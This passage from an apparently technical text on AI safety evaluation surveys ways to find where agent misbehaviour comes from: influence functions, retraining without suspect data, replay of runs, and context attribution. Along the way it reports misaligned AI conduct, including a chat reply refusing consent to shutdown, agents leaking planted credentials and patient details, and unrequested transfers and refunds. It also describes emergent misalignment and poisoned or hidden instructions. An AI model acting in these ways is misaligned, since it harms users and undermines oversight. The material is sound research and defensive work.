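Judging transcripts one at a time suits risks that developers already know. To discover new ones, they can have a model summarise each failure and look for patterns among the summaries. *ASSEBench*'s categories came partly from this kind of search, in which a model tagged the transcripts, FINCH grouped the tags, and experts revised the groups.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. For each misaligned episode, a model recorded what the developer wanted, what the agent did instead, any correction from the developer and the extra work that resulted. It had to support every episode with a quotation and write a description that made sense without the original session, so later searches can use these short descriptions instead of whole transcripts. Its instructions were to favour precision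 over recall and record only what it could observe directly. This guards against invented failures, but it probably misses harm that neither the developer nor the agent mentioned, such as the open link to the customer file.

As with guards, most flags would be false alarms if unsafe runs were rare. If 1% of the 20,574 sessions were unsafe, a judge with Gemini's error rates on R-Judge would correctly flag about 200 and wrongly flag about 840. But a judge's false alarm only adds reading time, and reading about 1,040 sessions is much easier than reading all of them.

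Computing time is also a constraint. On R-Judge's 564 transcripts, QwQ-32B took 5.8 hours on one graphics processor with precedents and 2.7 hours without, while ShieldAgent took 0.4 hours. At the same rates, 20,574 transcripts would take about 210 hours with QwQ-32B and precedents, and 13 with ShieldAgent. Real coding sessions are usually much longer than R-Judge's 206 words, so both judges would take longer on them. An operator could run the faster judge on everything and use precedents only for the transcripts it flags, but this would not catch any harm the faster judge missed.

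## Tracing misaligned behaviour to training examples

A judge can flag the transcript in which the payment agent sends Daniel 30 dollars instead of requesting it, but the verdict doesn't explain why. A misleading record in the prompt could be the cause. If the prompt contained nothing misleading, the agent probably learned the behaviour in training. Investigators can then use training-data attribution, which treats the training data as the retrieval store.

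### Similar examples and influential examples

An investigator can search by similarity of meaning, embedding the bad response and retrieving the training examples closest to it, just as a harness retrieves rules. This takes little compute and finds near-copies of the behaviour, but it doesn't account for what the model learned from each example. Two examples can be equally close to the bad response even if one changed the model's weights a lot and the other hardly at all.

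The other way is to estimate each example's influence on the model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics for this purpose. It estimates how the model's loss on a test example t would change if a training example z had slightly more weight in training. Loss measures prediction error, and for a language model it is high when the model gives the text a low probability. If t is the bad response, a lower loss means that the model is more likely to produce it. The formula is

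influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) has one number for each of the model's weights, showing how quickly the loss on z rises as that weight increases. Training on z moves the weights in the opposite direction. ∇L(t) is the corresponding gradient for the bad response, and the raised T means the formula multiplies matching numbers and adds the products. H, the Hessian, measures the curvature of the average loss over all the training data as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks weight changes that would worsen the model's predictions on many other examples and enlarges those that would barely affect them.

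A negative influence means that z makes the bad response more likely. Removing z from a training set of n examples should change the loss on t by about −influence/n.

A small made-up model shows how this can differ from similarity. The model represents each request as two numbers, x, with one weight for each, and chooses between the transfer tool and the request tool. For an example whose recorded action is a transfer, the gradient is −(1 − p) × x, where p is the trained model's probability of a transfer. The request to collect 30 dollars from Daniel is x = (4, 3), and the model wrongly chooses a transfer with p = 0.95, so ∇L(t) = −0.05 × (4, 3) = (−0.2, −0.15). Suppose H is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. The formula then divides the first product by 4 and leaves the second unchanged.

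| Training example, with a transfer as the recorded action | x | Cosine with the query | p | Gradient | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Send Daniel 30 dollars" | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.9 | (−0.3, −0.4) | −0.075 |
| "Collect the rent from Maria" | (0, 5) | 0.60 | 0.5 | (0, −2.5) | −0.375 |

A similarity search ranks the first example highest, although its recorded action is correct. The mislabelled second example has five times as much influence. The formula corrects similarity in two ways. Multiplying the query's x by each example's x gives 24 and 15, but dividing by H makes both 15. The model also already predicts the first example well, so training on it moves the weights less. Each example has only a small effect. In a set of 1,000 examples, removing the rent example would raise the loss on the bad response by only about 0.0004, which is why investigators usually remove many examples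 at once.

Koh and Liang retrained a simple handwritten-digit classifier with one training image removed at a time. The changes in loss closely matched the estimates. Some influential images were hard to guess, such as images of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7.

In a language model, H would have billions of rows and columns, so *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses an approximation to calculate influence in models with up to 52 billion weights. One query was a chat assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down and would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages shared short phrases with the reply but little of its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to "existing under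 their own authority". For the largest model, the top two passages shared few words with the reply but had a similar theme. The first came from a story in which a computer named Hal is sorry that its crew must leave, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training text, and they warn that the method describes small changes around the trained weights, so it may miss larger reorganisations during training. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most of their tasks. They attribute this to errors in approximating H, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

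### Training again without the suspects

Similarity and influence scores only predict how an example affected the model. The most direct test is to remove the retrieved examples and repeat the training from the same starting checkpoint, with everything else unchanged. Investigators also need a control run that removes an equal number of random examples, because a smaller training set or chance could change the behaviour too. If the behaviour is rarer without the retrieved examples than in the control run, those examples helped cause it. If it isn't, they may still have contributed, since the remaining examples may teach the same thing.

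Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, ran this test on a flaw that nobody had planted. They studied OLMo 2, an open chat model whose developer, AllenAI, publishes its training data and intermediate versions. After DPO, a fine-tuning method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the model sometimes carried out harmful requests that ended with an innocent instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It rarely did so when that instruction was missing, and before DPO it refused almost all the requests, with or without the instruction.

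Their search compares differences in the model's internal activity between responses, rather than their texts. For each training pair, they fed both responses to the model from before DPO and subtracted its average activity on the rejected response from that on the preferred one. They did the same with harmful and harmless responses to 150 prompts that triggered the flaw, and averaged the differences. They then ranked all 378,341 training pairs by cosine similarity to this average. Many of the top pairs had swapped labels, with a harmful answer as the preferred response and a refusal as the rejected one. GPT-4o had chosen the preferred responses from answers by 20 language models, so the errors apparently came from its grading.

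They then retrained the model after removing the top-ranked pairs or switching their labels. The table shows the share of harmful responses to 120 prompts with an added instruction. The share was 7.6% when the data was left unchanged.

| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 30,000 pairs removed | 30,000 pairs switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Influence estimated from gradients | 3.8% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
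| Toxicity ratings by a language model | 3.5% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Similarity of internal changes | 5.1% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The similarity method was the best at finding a large set of harmful pairs, but not at finding a small one. It was also the cheapest, at about $30 for the whole ranking, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for toxicity ratings. Switching random pairs produced almost half of the fall from 7.6% to 1.7%, so part of that improvement did not depend on which pairs the search found. Removing random pairs gave rates between 6.7% and 8.2%, which suggests that differences of about one percentage point could be due to chance.

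The ranking also showed that a few of the 20 models had written a disproportionate number of the suspect answers. A simpler repair was to remove all the data from the four most over-represented models. This lowered the harmful rate to 2.3% with almost no drop in the mathematics score, whereas switching 30,000 labels lowered that score from 72.5% to 68.2%.

### When narrow training has broad effects

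The mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2 resembled the behaviour they caused. The connection between training data and behaviour is less obvious in emergent misalignment, where narrow fine-tuning leads to misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. According to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when a chat model trained on insecure code argued for enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects other than code. Later studies produced the effect by training on subtly harmful medical, legal or financial advice, and by including narrow examples in a prompt.

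Vetter and colleagues looked for the origins of misaligned behaviour in human-written text. They fine-tuned four open chat models on bad advice and examined which features of the models' internal activity became stronger. One feature normally responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Artificially strengthening it in a well-behaved version of Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the answers misaligned. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 features of this kind. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces.

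These documents were relevant, but training on them did not reliably cause misalignment. With web clutter removed and a suitable prompt added to each document, they produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, in a run where 32% of answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new prompts and responses inspired by the same documents, training Gemma 3 on them produced 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% for responses inspired by random documents. The subject matter therefore contributed but was not enough on its own. The form of the text also mattered, either because of the question-and-answer format or because of something about text written by a model. The web documents were a substitute for the models' undisclosed training data, so the search could identify a kind of text but not the actual source.

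Influence searches can go wrong in a different way, by matching incidental details of the query. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give an example in which a chat model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to groups of examples about legal terms, tax relief and dining. Kowal and colleagues replaced L(t) in the formula with the strength of a concept in the model's internal activity:

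f(t) = v · a(t)

Here a(t) is the activity at one layer of the model and v is a direction that represents the concept, such as "evil". A positive influence now means the training example strengthens the concept. For the same answer, this method found examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

They tested it on two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four datasets: opinions, medical advice, code and maths solutions. Half of each dataset was sound and half was bad. They removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained the models, and had a language model rate the answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-scoring examples generally lowered the rating. Keeping only the top 10 to 20% could make a model much worse than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, Qwen's rating was about 1 after training on the whole dataset and roughly ten times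 that after training on only the top-scoring examples.

Kowal and colleagues report that concept influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets but was no faster than they were. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, while comparing each example's internal activity with v took 57 seconds. This comparison worked well when the training examples were close in subject to the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, whose text shows little sign of bad intent.

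The quick method did best on real data, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the quick method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, but an evil rating of 0.8. The harm was small to begin with, but the result suggests that a search can remove some of it without making the model less useful.

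### Which bad advice does the damage

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used three datasets that contained only bad advice, so a search could not succeed just by separating good examples from bad. The datasets covered cars, careers and education, and each had 5,900 training examples. In most of their experiments, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3, again without tools. They then asked the model 44 questions, ten times each, on subjects from household emergencies to what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 9, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned.

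The query for the influence search combined good and bad answers to the same question, with opposite signs. This cancels what the answers have in common, such as being in English, and leaves the difference in alignment. The team then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs for each condition. The results for career advice were as follows.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
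|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% rated most harmful | no significant change |
| 20% rated least harmful | about 47% |

The harmfulness ratings came from WildGuard, a model trained to recognise unsafe requests and responses. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard had an AUC of 0.9998, meaning it almost always ranked a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one. The influence scores had an AUC of only 0.92, yet removing the highest-scoring examples reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those WildGuard rated most harmful. How harmful an example looks is therefore an imperfect guide to how much it contributes to misalignment.

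The examples differed in their effect throughout the ranking. Training on the most influential tenth of the career advice produced a rate of misaligned answers 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth produced a rate 20 points lower. But even the less influential examples could misalign the model, which explains why removing the top fifth lowered the rate by only five points. An operator who found such a dataset would do better to discard all of it than to remove just the worst examples.

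Paulo and colleagues repeated the removal test on ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families. All became misaligned, and in each, removing the most influential examples had a larger effect than removing the least influential. Rankings of the examples were similar between two runs of the same model, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for careers and education. Filtering one model's training data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than filtering it with the model's own scores. An operator who changes to a new model therefore cannot rely on a list of dangerous examples made for the old one.

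The content of the examples only hints at what makes them influential. The most influential examples included advice to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency, and advice to get a certificate in typewriting to succeed in technology. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. The team had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to be more influential, but the correlations were moderate, and selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. An example's length and the model's loss on it barely predicted its influence.

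Part of the difference may come from how well the model learned the narrow task. After training on only the least influential fifth, the share of bad answers to questions like those in the training data fell from about 95% to just under 80%. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation for the rest. Paulo and Jaburi also worked on *Concept Influence*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

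### When the model generates its own training data

Attribution is harder in online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts at a task, called rollouts. Developers can train agents this way by rewarding them for completing tasks with tools. There is no fixed dataset to search, because the current version of the model generates each rollout during training. Removing an early rollout can therefore change everything the model produces later.

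In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) built a test called BehaviorTrace around a behaviour with a known cause. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model without tools, first learned from ten examples to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". In the reinforcement learning that followed, some early rollouts earned a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". A successful search should retrieve the rollouts that received the bonus.

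The standard methods found the steps at which the model was learning without identifying what it learned. About 40% of the rollouts they retrieved were correct, more than four times the rate expected by chance. But ranking rollouts by gradient size alone, without any reference to "QZXBT", did about as well, and slightly better in two of the three training runs. The training algorithm generates four responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. The bonus made the rewards differ, so it produced larger gradients. Among the steps at which the model was learning, no method did meaningfully better than chance.

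Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each response. The training logs held no text, so he generated new responses from a saved version of the model, and between 82% and 93% of them contained "QZXBT". A response without it was unusual for the model, so a simple measure of each response's probability under the model picked out the behaviour at least as well as the gradients. After correcting for this, the main gradient method had AUCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three training runs, where 0.5 is chance. Generating another set of responses from the second run's model changed its AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, so a single run could have suggested either that the method beats chance or that it doesn't.

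The search methods failed even though the rollouts they were looking for had a real effect. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, Nautiyal repeated the training without the rewarded rollouts, and the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing an equal number of other rollouts left the share unchanged. With only 20 test prompts, the smallest fall amounts to three prompts, but the share fell in all three runs.

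More promisingly, in all three runs the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in a similar direction to the gradient of the behaviour, provided that Nautiyal measured the behaviour where it occurred in real responses. The many other tokens in a whole response obscured this signal. An agent's transcript is usually much longer than a chat response, and the harmful part may be a single tool call, so investigators might do better to search with the tokens that call the transfer tool than with the whole transcript. However, Nautiyal tested only one made-up word, and behaviours spread over many steps may leave no such signal.

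## Separating what retrieval causes from what the model does anyway

Searching the training data makes sense only if the cause lies there. When the payment agent sends Daniel 30 dollars, the misleading record in its prompt is an obvious possible cause, but the model might have confused the two tools without it. We can test this by running the agent again without the record, which doesn't require retraining the model.

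### Replaying the run

Investigators restore the agent to the moment before the transfer, with the same model, instructions, tool results and sampling settings. They then run it with and without the retrieved record, using simulated tools so that no replay moves real money. The runs without the record are the no-retrieval baseline.

One run with the record and one without are not enough, because chance can decide the outcome. Suppose the agent makes the transfer in 70% of runs with the record and 15% of runs without it. In a single pair of runs, it will make the transfer with the record and not without it only 0.70 × 0.85 ≈ 60% of the time. If the record makes no difference and the agent makes the transfer in 20% of runs either way, a single pair will still give that result 0.20 × 0.80 = 16% of the time. Twenty runs of each kind would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases.

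Removing a retrieved record also shortens the prompt, which can change behaviour by itself. Investigators can check for this by replacing the record with unrelated text of the same length.

If retrieval was the cause, they next remove the retrieved items one at a time to find out which ones made a difference. Finally, they compare the unsafe part of the action, such as the tool, the amount or a leaked detail, with the text of the suspect items to see where it could have come from.

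### Counting what memory adds and removes

The same comparison can measure a whole system. In this invented example, an agent answers 200 test requests, or probes, twice, once with its memory and once without.

| | Safe without memory | Unsafe without memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe with memory | 168 | 2 | 170 |
| Unsafe with memory | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

Memory adds 20 unsafe responses and removes two, for a net rise in the unsafe rate from 6% to 15%. In the two removed cases, a stored note may have reminded the agent to ask for confirmation. The ten probes that get unsafe responses both with and without memory provide little evidence about memory's effect, although it may have made some of those responses worse.

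A measure that counts only additions gives 20/200 = 10% and leaves out the two removals. The error is small here, but it would be large for a memory full of safety rules, which might remove as many violations as it adds. Chance also inflates the measure. If every probe had a 20% chance of an unsafe response with or without memory, running each probe once in each condition would show about 32 additions and 32 removals. Counting only the additions would give 16% for a memory that had no effect.

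### Violations that rise as memory grows

*Remembering More, Risking More*, published in May 2026, applies this comparison to agents that accumulate memory through months of ordinary work, with no attacker involved. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes about a patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Every part of the memory works as designed, yet when another diabetic patient asks about medication, the search finds the first patient's notes and the agent puts them in its reply.

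Watching an agent with memory over time is not enough to show that memory causes its violations. The researchers ran an email agent with memory on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They also ran an agent with no memory, and the running total of violations climbed for both between January 2000 and August 2001. As the company approached collapse, emails became more frequent and more sensitive, which gave both agents more opportunities to commit violations.

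To remove this effect, the researchers kept the probes fixed and changed only the memory. At checkpoints 200 interactions apart, they reset the agent, replayed the first part of the email stream to build up its memory, and took a snapshot. They then ran the same 40 probes on the snapshot in read-only mode, so that no probe could affect another. Besides Enron mailboxes, they used two artificial streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar.

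A violation counts as memory-induced if it meets three conditions:

1. A judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rates the response with memory as unsafe.
2. It rates the response to the same probe without memory as safe.
3. The unsafe content matches something in the retrieved text.

This measure counts only additions, and the protocol compares one response of each kind. The third condition should screen out many chance differences, because a random mistake usually will not match a stored record.

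The researchers tested eight memory designs, five of which are shown in the table. The table includes the researchers' own scores, from 0 to 1, for how strongly each design's search favours recent items and how much of the text it returns is summary rather than original text. The rates are for the two artificial streams.

| Memory design | Favours recent items | Returns summaries | Memory-induced violations |
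|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term memory | 1.0 | 0 | flat, often 10–20% |
| Long-term memory | 0 | 0 | rose to about 30–50% |
| Generative Agents | 0.5 | 0.15 | rose to about 30–50% |
| MemTree | 0.1 | 0.45 | rose to about 30–50% |
| Self-controlled memory | 0.4 | 0.8 | rose to about 30–50% |

On Enron, the rates were about 5 to 15%, with the same trend and a similar ranking of designs. The researchers attribute the increases to broad searches and to summaries. The evidence for broad searches is stronger, because the rate also rose with long-term memory, which returned no summaries.

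Summaries can introduce errors that are not in the original records. In one case, two emails gave different employees severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000. The memory condensed these into a range for "European staff", and the agent then told a third employee, "You will receive £20,000."

These rates do not estimate how often violations happen in normal use, because the researchers chose the 40 probes from harmless requests on which at least one memory design had already failed in a pilot. They report the same upward trend at lower rates on randomly chosen probes, but give no figures. With 40 probes, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The trend is more reliable than any single rate, because every checkpoint used the same probes.

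The order of the emails mattered less than their content. When the researchers shuffled the emails completely before building the memory, several designs still became less safe as the memory grew. MemTree's rate fell substantially, probably because the order in which records arrive affects how it groups them.

### What the human labels confirm

A human reviewer checked 855 pairs of responses and found that the judge raised many false alarms. Only 29% of the judge's memory-induced labels for the registrar were correct, so the researchers treat their rates as upper limits. They argue that the judge's errors raise the rates equally at every memory length and so cannot create a trend.

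That argument is not entirely convincing. In the published counts, the judge wrongly flagged 17% of safe responses with memory but only 5% of those without it, so its errors depend at least on whether there is a memory. One common error was mistaking a user's own details for someone else's, which could happen more often as the memory fills with those details.

The human labels confirm that memory caused harm. The reviewer found 177 unsafe responses with memory (21%) and 83 without (10%). But the paper does not break these labels down by memory length, so the evidence for a rising trend still depends on the judge.

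Under the same labels, memory increased the number of unsafe responses by 94, but the reviewer classed only 81 as memory-induced. At least 13 responses were therefore unsafe only with memory but did not meet the third condition, tracing. Some of these may be due to chance. In others, memory may have changed the agent's behaviour without supplying the unsafe words.

Tracing an output to a retrieved memory does not prove that the output was harmful either. In one published example of a "confidentiality" violation, a student mentioned a course at a previous college without naming it, and the agent asked for the syllabus of CSIS-240. The course code clearly came from memory, but apparently from the same student's earlier email, so it is hard to see whose confidentiality the agent violated.

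### Planted passwords

Indirect effects of memory are easier to see in the paper's second set of tests. These used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms where an agent can use files, the command line and outside services, and keeps its memory in plain text files. In a typical case, a developer asks the agent for a script that checks whether a service is running, and the agent saves a note on how to do the check. In a later session, it follows the note and exposes passwords.

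The researchers planted unique strings, called canaries, as the credentials in the agent's files. The agent could read these files for its work but was never supposed to reveal the strings. A program searched for them in the agent's reply, the files it wrote and the log of its tool calls, so the result did not depend on a judge's opinion. Searching all three matters because an agent may leave a password out of its reply but still copy it into a log.

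The researchers kept the agent's unsafe note in every test and varied only the amount of harmless developer conversation around it, from none to 20,000 tokens, with 20 probes at each length. Violations increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw, a difference of four probes. No agent warned that it was doing something unsafe.

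The paper offers two explanations. A longer memory may draw the model's attention away from its safety instructions, or routine notes about services and settings may make handling credentials seem normal. The experiment can't separate them, because the added text was both long and about services and settings. Testing equally long notes on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help show which explanation is right.

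### Which passage was responsible

Removing one item at a time can miss the effect of retrieved items that have the same influence. Suppose two past cases in the payment agent's prompt, A and B, both show a transfer, and either is enough to mislead the model. If we remove only one, the other still misleads the model, so the test wrongly suggests that neither case matters.

| Cases in the prompt | Probability of a transfer |
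|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.87 |
| B only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing A lowers the probability by 0.02 and removing B lowers it by 0.03, so both look harmless. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging an item's effect over every order in which the items could enter the prompt. For A, that means averaging its effect when it comes first and when it follows B:

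value of A = ½ × [(0.87 − 0.05) + (0.90 − 0.88)] = 0.42

B's value is 0.43, so the two cases share the blame almost equally.

With many passages, there are too many orders to try. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by dividing the passages into groups and estimating a value for each group. It keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits them in half and repeats until each group holds one passage. To test the method, the researchers planted five false passages per question in the store, then ran a search that returned 50 passages for each question. Of the passages that TracLLM identified as responsible, 78 to 89% were planted, compared with 24 to 34% when passages were identified by removing one at a time.

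A much simpler test did almost as well. It gave the model each passage on its own and measured how likely the model was to produce the same false answer. This test scored 75 to 87% and took about two seconds per question, while TracLLM took 96 to 144 seconds. The planted passages suited it because each could usually cause the false answer by itself. It would fail if the model had to combine two passages, such as one saying that Alice is taller than Bob and another saying that Bob is taller than Charlie.

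Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of passages instead. For each set, they measure the probability p that the model would give its original response. They then fit a simple formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here v₁ is 1 if the first passage stayed in the prompt and 0 if it did not, and w₁ is that passage's score. The fitting method sets most scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few passages. It therefore needs few runs, and in one example 32 were enough to score 98 sentences. When the team hid malicious instructions in the text, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential part more than 95% of the time.

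Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish passages that caused a statement from passages that support it. If a model misreads a rule, a search for supporting text may find nothing, because the model's claim isn't in any passage. Removing passages and checking how the statement changes can still identify the misread rule. If no passage has much effect, the training data is the next place to search.

### Finding the cause in a long run

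An agent's history is harder to analyse than a set of retrieved passages. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) points out that many steps may separate an action from the part of the run that caused it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, replay the history in order and record how each new part changes the probability of the final action:

gain of part i = log p(action | parts 1 to i) − log p(action | parts 1 to i − 1)

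In one example, a customer asks about a late delivery and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. The method traces this to a memory of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings. The task did not fail, so a search for errors would have missed the refund.

Within the most influential part, they score each sentence by adding two quantities. One is the fall in the log-probability of the action when the sentence is missing, and the other compares the sentence alone with the full context. The terms for the full context cancel, which leaves

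score = log p(action | the sentence alone) − log p(action | everything else)

A high score therefore means that the sentence makes the action more likely than the rest of the text does. The team demonstrated the method on eight runs they had designed themselves, so it still needs a larger test. Replaying in order can also mislead when two records contain the same information, because most of the effect is attributed to the first.

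An action may also have several causes, depending on what the investigator wants to explain. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, give the example of an agent that cancels a flight. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the customer's first message explains which reservation it chose. Their benchmark therefore pairs each action with a specific question about it.

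They tested several methods on 1,041 such questions about runs by GPT-4.1. They substituted small open models for GPT-4.1 because investigators often cannot see a commercial model's probabilities. ContextCite and removing one step at a time ranked the right source first in only 32 to 45% of cases. The team's full system did so in 64.5%, and the best result from asking a leading commercial model to read the whole run was 60.4%. The benchmark's answers record where the basis for an action first appears in the visible history, which may differ from what caused the model to act, so the low scores do not prove that ContextCite misidentified causes.

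### Checking that a tool call has a source

Provenance analysis, which traces where data came from, can also stop an action before it runs. ProvenanceGuard, a guard designed by She and colleagues, checks whether each part of a proposed tool call has a basis in the user's request, the tool's documentation or the results of earlier calls. It checks only calls to tools that change something, such as those that send money or edit files.

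A language model first checks whether the tool suits the current step of the agent's plan. It then looks for the source of each parameter. A parameter doesn't have to match its source exactly, so a payment of $1,700 is acceptable if the user owes two months' rent at $850. Lastly, the model lists the actions that would fit the request, without seeing the one the agent proposed, so that it doesn't just justify that choice. If more than one action fits, the guard stops the agent, which can then ask the user.

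She and colleagues compared this with asking a model directly whether the action was misaligned. The table gives averages over 11 models, each of which judged every run five times.

| Runs | Direct question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, mostly after vague requests (148): missed | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned, WorkBench tasks (62): missed | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Aligned (34): stopped unnecessarily | 10.9% | 14.5% |
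| Successful WorkBench tasks (326): stopped | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The guard was best at recognising vague requests. The increase in unnecessary stops was not statistically significant, but with only 34 aligned runs the test could easily have missed a real increase. The guard also takes the agent's plan as given and does not check text the agent writes, such as the body of an email.

A source in the context does not make an action safe. ProvenanceGuard treats a traceable source as a reason to allow a call, whereas *Remembering More, Risking More* treats it as evidence that memory caused a violation. Both can be right about the same case. If an agent copies an account number from another customer's record, the number is traceable but belongs to the wrong person. She et al. suggest extending ProvenanceGuard to memory and retrieved documents. It would then also need to check whether each source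 was current, trustworthy and about the right person.

### Cutting off suspect memory

Memory can cause a violation only if the search returns something unsuitable, so a program can check the retrieved items before the agent writes anything. The monitor in *Remembering More, Risking More* compares the people and details in the request with those in each retrieved item. It uses this comparison, along with the items' ages, similarity scores and sources, to predict whether the response will contain a violation.

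The monitor caught 97.0% of memory-induced violations in the medical tests and 98.4% in the registrar tests. The paper shows its precision only in a chart, but the reported F1 scores of 0.692 and 0.573 allow an estimate:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

This gives about 54% for the medical tests and 40% for the registrar. Both figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over eight memory designs. They also measure agreement with the judge's labels, many of which were wrong.

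As with other guards, most alarms would be false on ordinary requests, because violations are rarer there than in the tests. If a fifth of the medical test cases were violations, a precision of 54% would mean that the monitor flagged about 21% of the safe cases. At that rate, it would wrongly flag roughly 2,000 of every 10,000 ordinary requests.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. The paper proposes three responses but reports no test of how well they work.

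- The harness can remove the flagged items and let the agent use the rest. This loses the least information, but fails if another item says the same thing.
- The agent can answer without memory. A false alarm then costs the user only whatever the memory would have contributed, which may be a lot if the request depends on an earlier conversation.
- The harness can send the request for verification. This suits a payment or a medical question, but a person could not check 2,000 false alarms for every 10,000 requests.

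Switching memory off selectively can be safer than switching it off altogether. In the invented example, the model would give 12 unsafe responses if it answered all 200 probes without memory. With a perfect monitor that switched memory off only for the 20 probes where it did harm, the model would give 10, because memory would still prevent the other two.

Deleting a bad record from the store is a more lasting remedy, but its content may survive elsewhere. When Das and colleagues removed their agents' memory tool, the planted goal often moved into ordinary files. Content can also survive in summaries. Deleting either severance email would not correct the summary that combined them, and some designs, such as MemoryBank, replace the original records with summaries. To trace and repair a bad summary, an operator needs a log of the records that went into it.

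## How ordinary web pages weaken refusals

Retrieval can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests even when every retrieved page is accurate and nobody has planted anything in the store. A model that would refuse a harmful request without retrieval may answer it after a search returns ordinary pages on the subject. Deleting bad records does not help in this case because the store contains none.

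### Safe documents, unsafe answers

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered every question once from its own knowledge and once with instructions to use only five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, selected by a standard keyword search. Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's safety classifier, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. Eight of the eleven models were considerably less safe with retrieval.

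To check whether harmful material in Wikipedia was weakening the refusals, the team also classified the documents. They counted a set of five as unsafe if two language models both flagged at least one document in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
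| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

An unsafe document did more damage than a safe one, but safe ones were far more common. For Llama-3-8B:

unsafe answers after safe documents = 0.947 × 7.9% ≈ 7.5%

unsafe answers after unsafe documents = 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 1.7%

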